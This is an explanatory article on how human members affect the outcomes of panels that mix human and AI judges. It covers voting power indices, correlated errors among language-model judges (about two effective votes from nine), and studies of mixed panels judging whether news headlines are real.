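# How human members affect the outcome of panels that mix human and AI judges or voters

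## What a mixed panel is and how a member's influence is measured

A mixed panel is a group of human and AI members who jointly produce one result, such as a verdict, a score, a ranking or a choice. A member is one person or one running instance of an AI model that casts a vote or gives a judgement. The AI members are usually large language models, which are programs trained on text that can answer questions and grade work in ordinary language. An aggregation rule, such as majority vote, combines the members' judgements into the result. The human share is the fraction of the total voting weight that people hold. For example, if one of nine equal voters is a person, the human share is about 11%. The human share is a poor guide to how much people affect the result.

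Panels differ in how much members know about one another's views when they answer. On some panels, everyone answers alone. In much data labelling, for example, several people mark the same online comment as abusive or harmless without conferring, and a language model may supply one of the marks. On other panels, members see other answers before they vote. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) read the opinions of one, three or five AIs before making a decision. Members may also deliberate, exchanging arguments before they give final answers. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports 20 games of Werewolf, each with one person and seven language models. In this parlour game, a hidden minority tries to talk the others into voting out the wrong players. Members who speak before a vote can affect the outcome by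 changing other members' votes as well as by casting their own, and a count of ballots does not measure that added influence.

### Finding a fact and finding what people want

Some panels exist to establish a fact, such as whether a news story is true or which disease a patient has. On such a panel, human and AI votes are both evidence, and the only reason to include a human vote is that it is more often right than an AI vote, or wrong in different cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this perspective epistemic, meaning that decisions are judged against an external standard of correctness, regardless of whether anyone had a right to take part.

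Other panels exist to find out what people think or want, so a human vote is part of what is being measured and an AI vote is at best an estimate of one. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI "personas" that guessed how absent voters would have voted in 363 election and budgeting scenarios. A persona's vote is wrong if it differs from the one the absent person would have cast. Outcomes were much more vulnerable to these errors under ordinary majority voting than under the alternative "fair" voting method. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) also used people's own participation as the standard. Its AI agents debated policy on behalf of people and closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between a process run by a single AI and one in which people took part directly.

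Data labelling falls between the two. Often there is no answer key, and human judgement defines the correct label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) distinguish two goals in *AltRA-Test*. Most researchers want one label per item and care about the signal that the human labellers share. Others study the disagreement itself. An AI member that makes the panel more unanimous helps the first group but hinders the second, because it hides the variation they want to record.

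### Rules for combining the answers

Under simple majority, each member has one vote, and the option with more than half the votes wins. Under approval voting, each member marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. Approval voting suits a panel that must pick a few items from a long list. A member who approves everything has no effect on the outcome.

Weighted voting gives each member's vote a fixed number of points and compares the totals for each option. Simple majority voting is the case where every vote gets the same number of points. Averaging applies to scores rather than choices. If one of nine equally weighted markers raises a score by nine points, the mean rises by one point, whatever scores the other eight gave. Under majority rule, the same member's vote would change the outcome on only a few items.

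The classic result on how well voting finds the truth is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It assumes that every member is more likely to be right than wrong (in the simplest version, all with the same probability) and that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right grows with the size of the panel and approaches certainty. Nine independent members who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 73% of the time; if each is right 80% of the time, the majority is correct 98% of the time. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) point out in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* that if independent members are even slightly worse than chance, adding more of them drives the majority's accuracy towards zero.

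Independence is the harder condition to meet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, secret ballots do not secure it, because members who never speak to each other may still have read the same evidence or learned the same concepts, and such common causes push their votes the same way. An analyst can try to restore independence by holding the common causes fixed and looking at each kind of case separately, but in some cases the shared evidence misleads, and there the members are worse than chance. Language models have a great deal in common, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

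Equal votes are also not the best use of unequal members. Suppose the members are independent and each one's chance p of being right is known. The rule most likely to reach the right answer is then a weighted majority in which each member's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) is an early treatment of the problem and uses the example of a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. Berend and Sapir state the criterion in *The range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. If p is the probability that a member is right, the panel multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) of everyone who favours the first option, does the same for the second, and chooses the option with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums,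 so the rule is a weighted vote in which each member's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). A member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses at random gets zero. A member who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts against the option they choose.

These weights can let one member decide every case. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of five experts with accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The best expert's weight exceeds the other four combined, so the panel always follows that expert and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under simple majority. Applying these weights to a panel of people and language models raises another problem, because it requires an estimate of how reliable each member is on the task.

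### Three measures of influence

Four of those five experts have a vote with positive weight but no influence. Voting theorists therefore look at whether a vote is decisive, meaning that switching it, with all the others fixed, would change the panel's result. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) explain that a decisive voter can bring about either Yes or No, while any other voter faces an outcome that is already settled. They add that voters can get the result they want without having any power, as everyone does when a vote is unanimous. So how often a panel agrees with its human member does not measure that member's influence.

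The standard way to count decisive votes is the Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965. On a panel of n members, the other members can vote in 2^(n−1) combinations, and a member's absolute index is the share of those combinations in which that member's vote would be decisive. A normalised version rescales the members' counts so that they add up to one. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, describes the best-known case of a member whose vote had weight but no power. From 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had a vote in what is now the Council of the European Union but could never affect the outcome. The threshold and every other country's weight were even numbers, so Luxembourg's single vote could never raise a losing total to the threshold.

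A member's influence can also exceed its share of the weight. In one of Petróczy's calculations, a voter with 20% of the weight faces 100 small voters who share the rest, and the large voter's normalised index is 74%. The small votes tend to cancel each other out, which leaves the large vote to decide the outcome.

They cancel because the index treats every vote as an independent toss of a fair coin. This is reasonable for judging a constitution before anyone knows what will come up for a vote, but it is a bad description of judges looking at the same evidence. Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, found that positive correlation among the other members' votes makes near-ties rarer and so tends to reduce an independent member's power. Kaniovski and Das (2014), in *Measuring Voting Power in Games with Correlated Votes Using Bahadur's Parametrisation*, simulated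 all possible voting games with up to six players and likewise found that the standard indices tend to overstate power when votes are positively correlated.

Data from AI panels are consistent with this. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models from different companies judge whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct. Changing a single vote could alter the verdict only when the panel split 4–3, which happened in 16.2% of cases. Only the four judges on the winning side of such a split are decisive, so the average judge was decisive about 9% of the time, compared with 31% if all the judges had voted by coin flip. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge with the result of a partial software test. Although the test was right 87.6% of the time by itself, it raised the panel's accuracy by less than two points, from 82.4%, and the whole gain came from the close votes.

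That swap is an example of the other common approach, the replacement test, which compares a panel's results with those it gives when an AI replaces a human member, or the reverse. Researchers who label data have developed it furthest, because they want to know when AI can replace paid labellers. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out each human labeller in turn and test whether the AI or that person agrees better with the remaining humans. The AI qualifies if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it matches or beats at least half of the people.

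Omar and colleagues build a mixed panel by drawing three human labels for each item and replacing one with a model's label. They then compare how far the members of each panel agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model passes if the statistics rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. The task affected the results most. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement was 0.90 on the human panel and 0.61 on the best mixed panel.

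A model can fail such a test even when the swap barely changes average agreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes a test in which an AI replaced each human coder in turn. The AI passed on film ratings. It failed on political fact-checks, although the panels that included it had nearly the same agreement score as the all-human panel. The effect of the swap depended on which person the AI replaced.

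An AI that passes such a test fits in with the other members, but swapping it in can still remove a minority view. In simulations by Omar and colleagues with a larger and a smaller camp of labellers, a model that simply followed the larger camp passed at high rates. The same problem affects rater equivalence, a measure in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) that expresses an AI's worth as a number of human raters. An AI worth three raters from one political camp may be worth fewer from another. These tests also measure agreement among members rather than the panel's verdict. Under majority rule, replacing a member changes the verdict only if that member's vote was decisive and the AI votes differently.

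Neither approach captures persuasion. Kaniovski's *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent* defines voting power to exclude influence exerted by means other than voting, though such influence can increase or reduce voting power. Where members see or hear each other, the natural measure is how far the others move towards someone's view. For numerical answers, the usual formula divides the distance a person moved by the distance between their first answer and the one they heard. Someone who first says 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway. This formula requires answers from both before and after the contact. In *More Isn't Always Better*, one measure recorded only whether the final answer matched the AI majority. The study did not treat a rise in that measure as proof of greater reliance on AI, because the other indicators had not risen. People and AI agents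 can also each move towards the other's view. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) examines whose expressions shape the convention that people and AI agents come to share.

### One human and eight AI members

On a panel of nine, with one person and eight AIs, that decides yes-or-no questions by simple majority, five votes win. The person's vote decides the outcome only when the AIs split 4–4, and how often that happens depends entirely on how the AIs vote.

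| How the eight AIs vote | How often the human is decisive |
|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 27% |
| Each is independently right 60% of the time | 23% |
| Each is independently right 80% of the time | 4.6% |
| Each is independently right 90% of the time | 0.5% |
| All eight always agree | never |

The top row is the Banzhaf index. Eight members can vote in 256 ways, and 70 of these are 4–4 splits. At 80% accuracy, each split has probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴, and the total probability of a split is 4.6%. The human share is 11% in every row.

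On a panel that looks for facts, it is not necessarily a problem that the human's vote is decisive in only 4.6% of cases, because this happens when the AIs are usually right. With eight independent AIs, each right 80% of the time, the panel is right 96.7% of the time if the human votes by coin toss and 99.0% if the human is always right. Replacing a human who is right 80% of the time with a ninth AI of the same kind changes the verdict in about 1.5% of cases.

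In the last row, the eight AIs always agree. If each is right 80% of the time, so is the panel, and a human who knows the answer in the other 20% is outvoted eight to one. No single AI is decisive either, since switching one AI's vote leaves at least seven votes on the same side. But when all eight are instances of one model, a new version of that model can change all eight votes at once. Kaniovski treats a bloc that always votes together as one member with the bloc's total weight. Under that approach, this is a panel of two members with weights of eight and one, and the human's vote, like Luxembourg's, can never change the result.

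Equal votes therefore need not mean equal influence, even when the AIs don't always agree. If the correlation between every pair of AI votes is only 0.1, and yes and no are equally likely, Kaniovski's formula gives the human a 16% chance of being decisive and each AI a 19% chance. These figures depend on how the correlation arises. If the AIs all copy a single random vote one time in ten and otherwise vote independently at random, the correlation is still 0.1, but every member is decisive 25% of the time.

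A larger weight increases the human's influence only if the AIs sometimes disagree. With three votes instead of one, the human is decisive whenever the AIs split 5–3 or closer, which raises the chance of being decisive in the 80% row from 4.6% to 20%. If the eight AIs always agree, three votes give the human no more influence than one. The human would need more than eight votes, and would then decide every question alone.

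## Nine AI judges that carry about two independent votes

How often a lone human decides a panel's result depends on how alike the AI votes are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how alike the votes of nine AI judges were. The judges came from seven model families, with two each from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and Meta (Llama 4 Maverick and Scout), and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The panel had no human members, but Kohli scored it against a standard supplied by people.

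Kohli sampled 1,000 questions from each of three datasets of language inference, the task of working out what follows from a short text. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads a passage and decides whether it makes a statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. For example, one SNLI passage describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the statement is that she is listening to music. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more likely of two explanations for how one event led to another.

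Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, had already collected 100 labels for every item from online workers who had passed a screening test. On the headphones item, 93 of the 100 workers said that the passage leaves the question open. Kohli counted a judge's answer as an error if it differed from the most common human label, so the panel's error rate is how often a majority of AIs would have overridden the most common answer from 100 people. It was 28% on MNLI, 22% on SNLI and 11% on AlphaNLI.

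### Counting the independent votes

To see how far two judges err on the same items, Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every item and computed the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. If one judge is wrong with probability a, the other with probability b, and both at once with probability c, then

φ = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

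Phi is 0 if two judges are wrong together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Averaged over the 36 pairs of judges, it was 0.391 on MNLI. The most similar pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Each was wrong on about 32% of items. A phi of 0.603 means that both were wrong on about 23% of items, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

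The formula that turns this average into a number of votes comes from survey sampling. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do, and the statistician Leslie Kish proposed a correction for this in the 1960s. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, later showed that a statistical model supports it. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

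n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Averaging k independent, equally noisy measurements divides the variance by k. If each pair of measurements has correlation φ, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)φ times as large, so the average is only as precise as one taken over n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent measurements. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 here, so adding more judges of this kind would never yield three independent votes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed the general principle that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

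The result barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' answers more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Using models from different companies did not help much. Two models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than two from different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each family carried 1.93 effective votes.

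People scored higher, with effective numbers of 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three datasets. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from its pool of 100 and treated them as ten interchangeable voters, so these figures do not describe a fixed group of people who answered every question. Drawing nine labels, to match the nine AIs, would give about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. Labels from a real group with a shared background might also be more alike than randomly drawn ones.

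A high effective number doesn't guarantee good judgement, since nine coin tosses have an effective number of nine. Some of the human advantage is noise of this kind. Figures in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) imply that two people picked at random would give the same label on only about 55% of MNLI items.

### Why the panel did no better than its best member

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
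|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, nine AIs | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| AI panel matches the human majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single AI matches it | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Simulated panel of independent AIs matches it | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| A second group of 100 people matches it | 86% | 94% | 97% |

On SNLI and AlphaNLI, one judge alone agreed with people more often than the panel did. On MNLI, the panel led by 0.2 points, or two items in 1,000.

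The fifth row shows how the panel might have done if its judges had been independent, as the Condorcet jury theorem requires. For each label that people favoured, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each possible label, with separate rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. A simulation drew nine independent votes from those rates, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority each time. The real panel scored below the simulated one by 22.0 points on MNLI, 14.0 on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI. Shared difficulty, as measured by these three levels of disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the MNLI gap. In a separate test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the average correlation between judges fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

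The 94% for MNLI may be too demanding a benchmark. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 items from each dataset, and on MNLI this group's majority label matched the first group's only 86% of the time, so some of the 22 points are probably out of reach for any panel.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement without seeing the human labels, did worse than a plain majority on MNLI and closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI, its best result. Weighting judges by their accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other two datasets. The gain on MNLI was small because the judges' accuracies there range only from 64% to 72%. The four best judges together have less weight than the five worst, so the weights matter only when the vote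 is tied. Even log-odds weights would let four judges outvote five in just one of the 126 possible ways to split the panel. Kohli also tried weights designed to cancel out correlated errors. These closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two chatbot answers, but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

The comparison with the best single judge slightly favors that judge, because identifying the best one requires the human labels. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that among panels of three drawn from 30 language models, majority voting beat the strongest member in 10% of cases. When the strongest member was chosen using separate data, which corrects for this advantage, the figure was still only 19%.

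### What a tenth vote could change

Kohli reports the panel's accuracy on MNLI for each way the nine votes split. We can use those figures to calculate how many AI verdicts contradicted the human majority, and which of them a single added voter could have affected.

| How the nine AIs voted | Items | Verdict contradicted the human majority | Effect a tenth vote could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine agreed | 319 | 29 (9%) | none |
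| Eight agreed | 178 | 38 (21%) | none |
| Seven agreed | 159 | 56 (35%) | none |
| Six agreed | 176 | 68 (39%) | none |
| Five agreed, lead of two or three | 29 | 15 (52%) | none |
| Lead of one | 128 | 68 (53%) | force a tie |
| Tie for first place | 11 | 6 (55%) | break the tie |

Adding one human to the panel could not have changed any of its 319 unanimous verdicts, although 29 of them went against the majority of 100 people. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The AI panel disagreed with the human majority on 280 items in total, and a tenth vote would have made no difference on 206 of them. The other 74 were close votes, where one human could have changed the result if ties were settled in the human's favour. Across all close votes, the AI majority was wrong slightly more often than right, so a human vote is most useful in the few cases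 where it can change the result.

A person can add more independent information to the panel than another AI would, without having more power to change the result. If the panel adds a tenth AI that resembles the other nine, the effective number of votes rises from 2.18 to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.391) = 2.21. If it instead adds a person, we have to assume how closely the person's errors correlate with each AI's, because Kohli did not measure this. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, 36 of the panel's 45 pairs have a correlation of 0.391 and nine have 0.1. The average is then 0.333, and the effective number rises to 2.50. That increase is about ten times the increase from the extra AI. Under majority rule, however, the person and the extra AI would each have one vote and could affect the same 139 items.

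Giving the person more weight brings their influence on the verdict closer to the share of information they add. If the panel averaged its members' judgements and all were equally noisy, the most precise average would weight the person about 3.6 times as heavily as each AI and be worth 2.81 independent votes. With that weight, the person's vote would be decisive on 312 MNLI items instead of 139, but no unanimous verdict would change.

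### When people themselves disagree

The human majority is not always the right answer to these questions. For MNLI and SNLI, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed. When they collected 100 labels per item, the majority label changed on 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. Some items have no settled reading. For example, the workers split 50–50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute "is falling to safety".

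When the AI panel disagreed with most people, it often sided with a human minority. All nine judges differed from the human majority on 51 MNLI items. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer on these items, most of which came from the third of the dataset that divided people most. Ambiguity explains only part of the judges' lack of independence. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli still found only 2.67 effective votes among the nine judges.

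Li and colleagues addressed this objection by comparing the panel's whole spread of labels with the spread among the 100 people, so that a minority label no longer counts simply as a mistake. Their panel had 32 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It matched the human spread about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Doubling the panel to 64 models would add about a tenth of a person. To find out how people read these sentences, asking four people is more accurate than polling all 32 models.

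Kohli tested models released in 2024 and 2025, but the finding also holds for the newer panel. Scored by Kohli's method, its 32 models carried 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. These figures imply average error correlations between 0.43 and 0.49, higher than among Kohli's nine models.

AI can represent people better when it estimates the share of a group that holds a view, which, unlike a single vote, can express disagreement. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. One model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own labels. They still see a need for people where a group is small or poorly represented in the training data, and where taking part matters in its own right.

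### Panels that share errors and still do well

A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate, because the effective number of votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors they make. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.41 independent votes, but their majority was right 93% of the time. Five small open-weight models were equivalent to 2.77 independent votes and were right 71% of the time.

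Adding less similar members can help a panel even if they are less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Suitable swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, though the researchers chose the swaps and scored them on the same items. These results indirectly support adding a person who is no more accurate than the AIs but makes different mistakes.

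How often a unanimous panel is wrong also depends on the task. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had seven models, each with three different prompts, check whether product listings supported claims about attributes like colour or material. These 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority vote still did better than any single judge. An expert reviewed 100 of their unanimous verdicts and overturned none. On MNLI, 9% of unanimous verdicts went against the human majority. Product listings usually leave less room for interpretation than MNLI's ambiguous sentences.

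Mistaken judges are also less likely to agree when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, counted how often every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 competition mathematics problems, where the wrong answers varied, but it happened on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of the questions in a broad multiple-choice test. On AlphaNLI, which offers two options, any two judges who are wrong must give the same answer. A human who is right on a mathematics problem may need only one or two AI judges to agree with them to win the vote, because the others are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer.

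## People and language models judging whether headlines are real

The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had no human members, so its results are only indirect evidence of what a person would add. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared panels of people, panels of language models and mixed panels at judging whether news headlines were real. Whether adding people helped depended on how the panel combined its members' ratings. When panels of eight averaged the ratings, replacing some randomly chosen models with people lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 64.1%. When an algorithm weighted the members separately for each type of headline, the same replacement raised accuracy from 70.1% to 77.7%.

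### Swapped headlines as a test of bias

The human answers came from an earlier experiment by Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024), reported in *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*. They collected 120 real headlines that contrasted men with women, older with younger people, or white people with African Americans, and made a false version of each by swapping the two groups. For example, they changed a headline saying that more men than women felt better off than a year earlier to say that more women did. They recruited 200 people online, who each rated how likely 48 headlines were to be real, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 1. The participants worked alone and typically spent about 11 seconds on each headline.

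Abels and Lenaerts later gave the same headlines to 18 models from seven companies, the newest from December 2024. Each prompt included four other headlines of the same type with the expected answers. The researchers then formed panels of 2 to 16 members from the stored answers. The average person was right 55.0% of the time. Every model did better, from 55.4% for the weakest to 72.1% for the best, GPT-4o.

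To measure bias, Abels and Lenaerts compared ratings of headlines that favour one group, g, with ratings of headlines that favour the other, g′:

Δ = (average rating of headlines favouring g) − (average rating of headlines favouring g′)

They calculated Δ separately for genuine and altered headlines, so each Δ compares headlines that are either all genuine or all altered. A positive Δ means that raters more readily believed good news about white people, men or older people. On genuine headlines about ethnicity, Δ was +0.24 for the models' average rating, or about one step on the five-point scale, and +0.17 for people.

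The genuine headlines that favour white people report different events from those that favour African Americans, so they might be more believable. If their topics are more believable regardless of which group is favoured, this raises Δ among genuine headlines but lowers it among altered ones, in which the groups are swapped. For ethnicity, Δ was positive in both sets, for both people and models, so differences between topics cannot fully explain it.

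A positive Δ does not necessarily reflect prejudice. Someone who knows that white Americans are wealthier on average might lean the same way when unsure about a headline. Doing so would not help on this test, which has equal numbers of genuine headlines favouring each side.

### How alike the members' errors are

Abels and Lenaerts measured the similarity of members' errors with the Q-statistic, which the statistician Udny Yule introduced in 1900. For any two members, let N₁₁ be the number of headlines both judge correctly, N₀₀ the number both get wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right. Then

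Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

Q is 0 if the two members' errors are independent and 1 if one of them is never right when the other is wrong. Suppose two members are both right on 50 of 100 headlines and both wrong on 30, and each is right alone on 10. Q is then (1,500 − 100) / (1,500 + 100), or 0.875. The phi coefficient for the same answers is 0.58, so Q values look higher than the phi correlations reported for the nine AI judges.

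The average Q was 0.387 for human panels, 0.548 for mixed panels and 0.855 for model panels. At the model panels' average, the odds that one member of a pair is right are about 13 times as high when the other is right as when the other is wrong. At the human panels' average, they are a little over twice as high.

People were right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing and also lowers Q, but their errors had a pattern. When panels of eight averaged their ratings, the human panel recognised 79% of the altered headlines about ethnicity, compared with 57% for the model panel. People were too sceptical of the genuine headlines about ethnicity, accepting 48% of them, compared with 62% for the models. On headlines about age, people were too trusting and caught only 43% of the altered versions. The human panel was more accurate than the model panel on ethnicity (about 64% compared with 60%)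 and less accurate on age and gender.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to tell real photographs of things like damaged goods from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with each other and largely uncorrelated with people's. The models never labelled a real photograph as fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest image generator. People's accuracy on that generator was 48.5%, no better than chance, so it helped little there that their errors were independent of the models'.

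### Why averaging does not remove a shared bias

Averaging removes a bias only if members lean in opposite directions. On altered headlines about gender, 16 of the 18 models more readily judged the versions that favoured women to be real. This lean was statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance variation between headlines, in only a minority of the models. It was significant in the averaged panel because averaging reduced the models' individual differences but kept the tendency they shared.

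The bias did not get larger on Abels and Lenaerts's measure, Δ, although they describe the result as amplifying the bias. The panel's Δ was −0.11, the same as the mean of the 18 models' own values. The two are always equal because Δ is a difference between averages.

A shared lean can still affect a panel's yes-or-no verdicts more than one member's. Suppose the evidence on a headline is useless, and each model's rating averages 0.55 if the headline favours women and 0.45 if it favours men, with independent random variation (a standard deviation of 0.25). A single model would rate the headline above 0.5, and so call it real, 58% of the time if it favours women and 42% if it favours men. With the average rating of eight such models, those figures would be 71% and 29%. The gap in verdicts would grow from 16 points to 43, while the gap in average ratings would stay at 0.10.

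Adding people did not cancel the models' biases on ethnicity or gender, because people were biased in the same direction. On genuine headlines about ethnicity, the mixed panel's Δ under simple averaging was +0.21, between the models' +0.24 and the people's +0.17.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging failed in a similar way on rough numerical estimates. Averaging 15 models would have cut their bias by a factor of 3.87 if their errors had been independent. In one set of tests the actual factor was 1.00, so averaging had almost no effect.

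### Learning how much weight to give each member

Abels and Lenaerts compared simple averaging with two rules that learn weights from headlines whose answers are known. The first rule gives each member one fixed weight, chosen to make the panel's weighted average as accurate as possible. The second can give a member different weights for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. If φ(h) is the category of headline h, p is a member's rating and w is that member's weight in the category, the panel's rating is

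p̄(h) = Σ w(member, φ(h)) × p(member, h)

To learn the category weights, they used ExpertiseTrees, an algorithm introduced by Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making*. The algorithm starts with one set of weights for every headline. It then tries splitting the headlines into two groups, such as ethnicity in one and age and gender in the other, and learns separate weights for each. If the groups contain n₁ and n₂ headlines, and V is the average performance of a set of weights, the algorithm keeps the split only if

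n₁V₁ + n₂V₂ > (n₁ + n₂)V

It then tries to split the new groups in the same way. This test helps avoid needless splits, which would leave fewer examples for learning each set of weights.

The table gives results for panels of eight, with the learned weights tested on headlines not used to set them. The "top" models are those with the highest scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Each cell shows accuracy on all headlines, followed by Δ on genuine headlines about ethnicity.

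| Panel of eight | Simple average | Fixed learned weights | Category weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 61.1% (+0.17) | 67.1% (+0.12) | 74.9% (+0.08) |
| Random models only | 65.2% (+0.24) | 70.3% (+0.14) | 70.1% (+0.14) |
| People and random models | 64.1% (+0.21) | 70.4% (+0.11) | 77.7% (+0.05) |
| Top models only | 65.4% (+0.24) | 73.8% (+0.15) | 75.2% (+0.11) |
| People and top models | 67.8% (+0.23) | 77.2% (+0.13) | 81.3% (+0.04) |

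Comparing a mixed panel with the model-only panel above it shows the effect of replacing some models with people. With random models, this changed accuracy by −1.1 points under simple averaging, +0.1 under fixed weights and +7.6 under category weights. Only the last change is clearly meaningful, because an accuracy of 65% measured on 240 headlines has a standard error of about three points. Under simple averaging, only the mixed panels with top models beat both human-only and model-only panels, although Abels and Lenaerts conclude that mixed panels do so under both simple and weighted averaging.

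Moving from fixed to category weights added 7.8 points to the human panel and nothing to the panel of randomly chosen models. Under the fixed rule, a person who is good at spotting false headlines about ethnicity but believes almost any headline about age gets a single middling weight. Category weights let the panel rely on that person only on headlines about ethnicity. In mixed panels, the algorithm gave the most weight to accurate members, who were usually models, and to groups of people whose answers complemented theirs.

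Some of the gain probably came from correcting people's blanket trust in headlines about age and distrust of those about ethnicity. Abels and colleagues found that in the original human experiment, people's average rating was on the right side for both versions of a headline in only 52 of the 120 pairs. With ExpertiseTrees, this rose to 97.

Mixed panels that used category weights also showed no statistically significant bias. Human members helped most with ethnicity bias, where the model-only panels still had a Δ of +0.11 or more on genuine headlines. On altered headlines about gender, learned weights reduced the random-model panel's Δ from −0.11 to −0.03 without any human members.

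### Larger panels

Under simple averaging, panels of randomly chosen models stopped improving at about four members, while human panels kept improving as they grew. Mixed panels started between the two and caught up with the model panels. With category weights, model panels did better than human panels at small sizes but worse at large sizes, and mixed panels gained the most.

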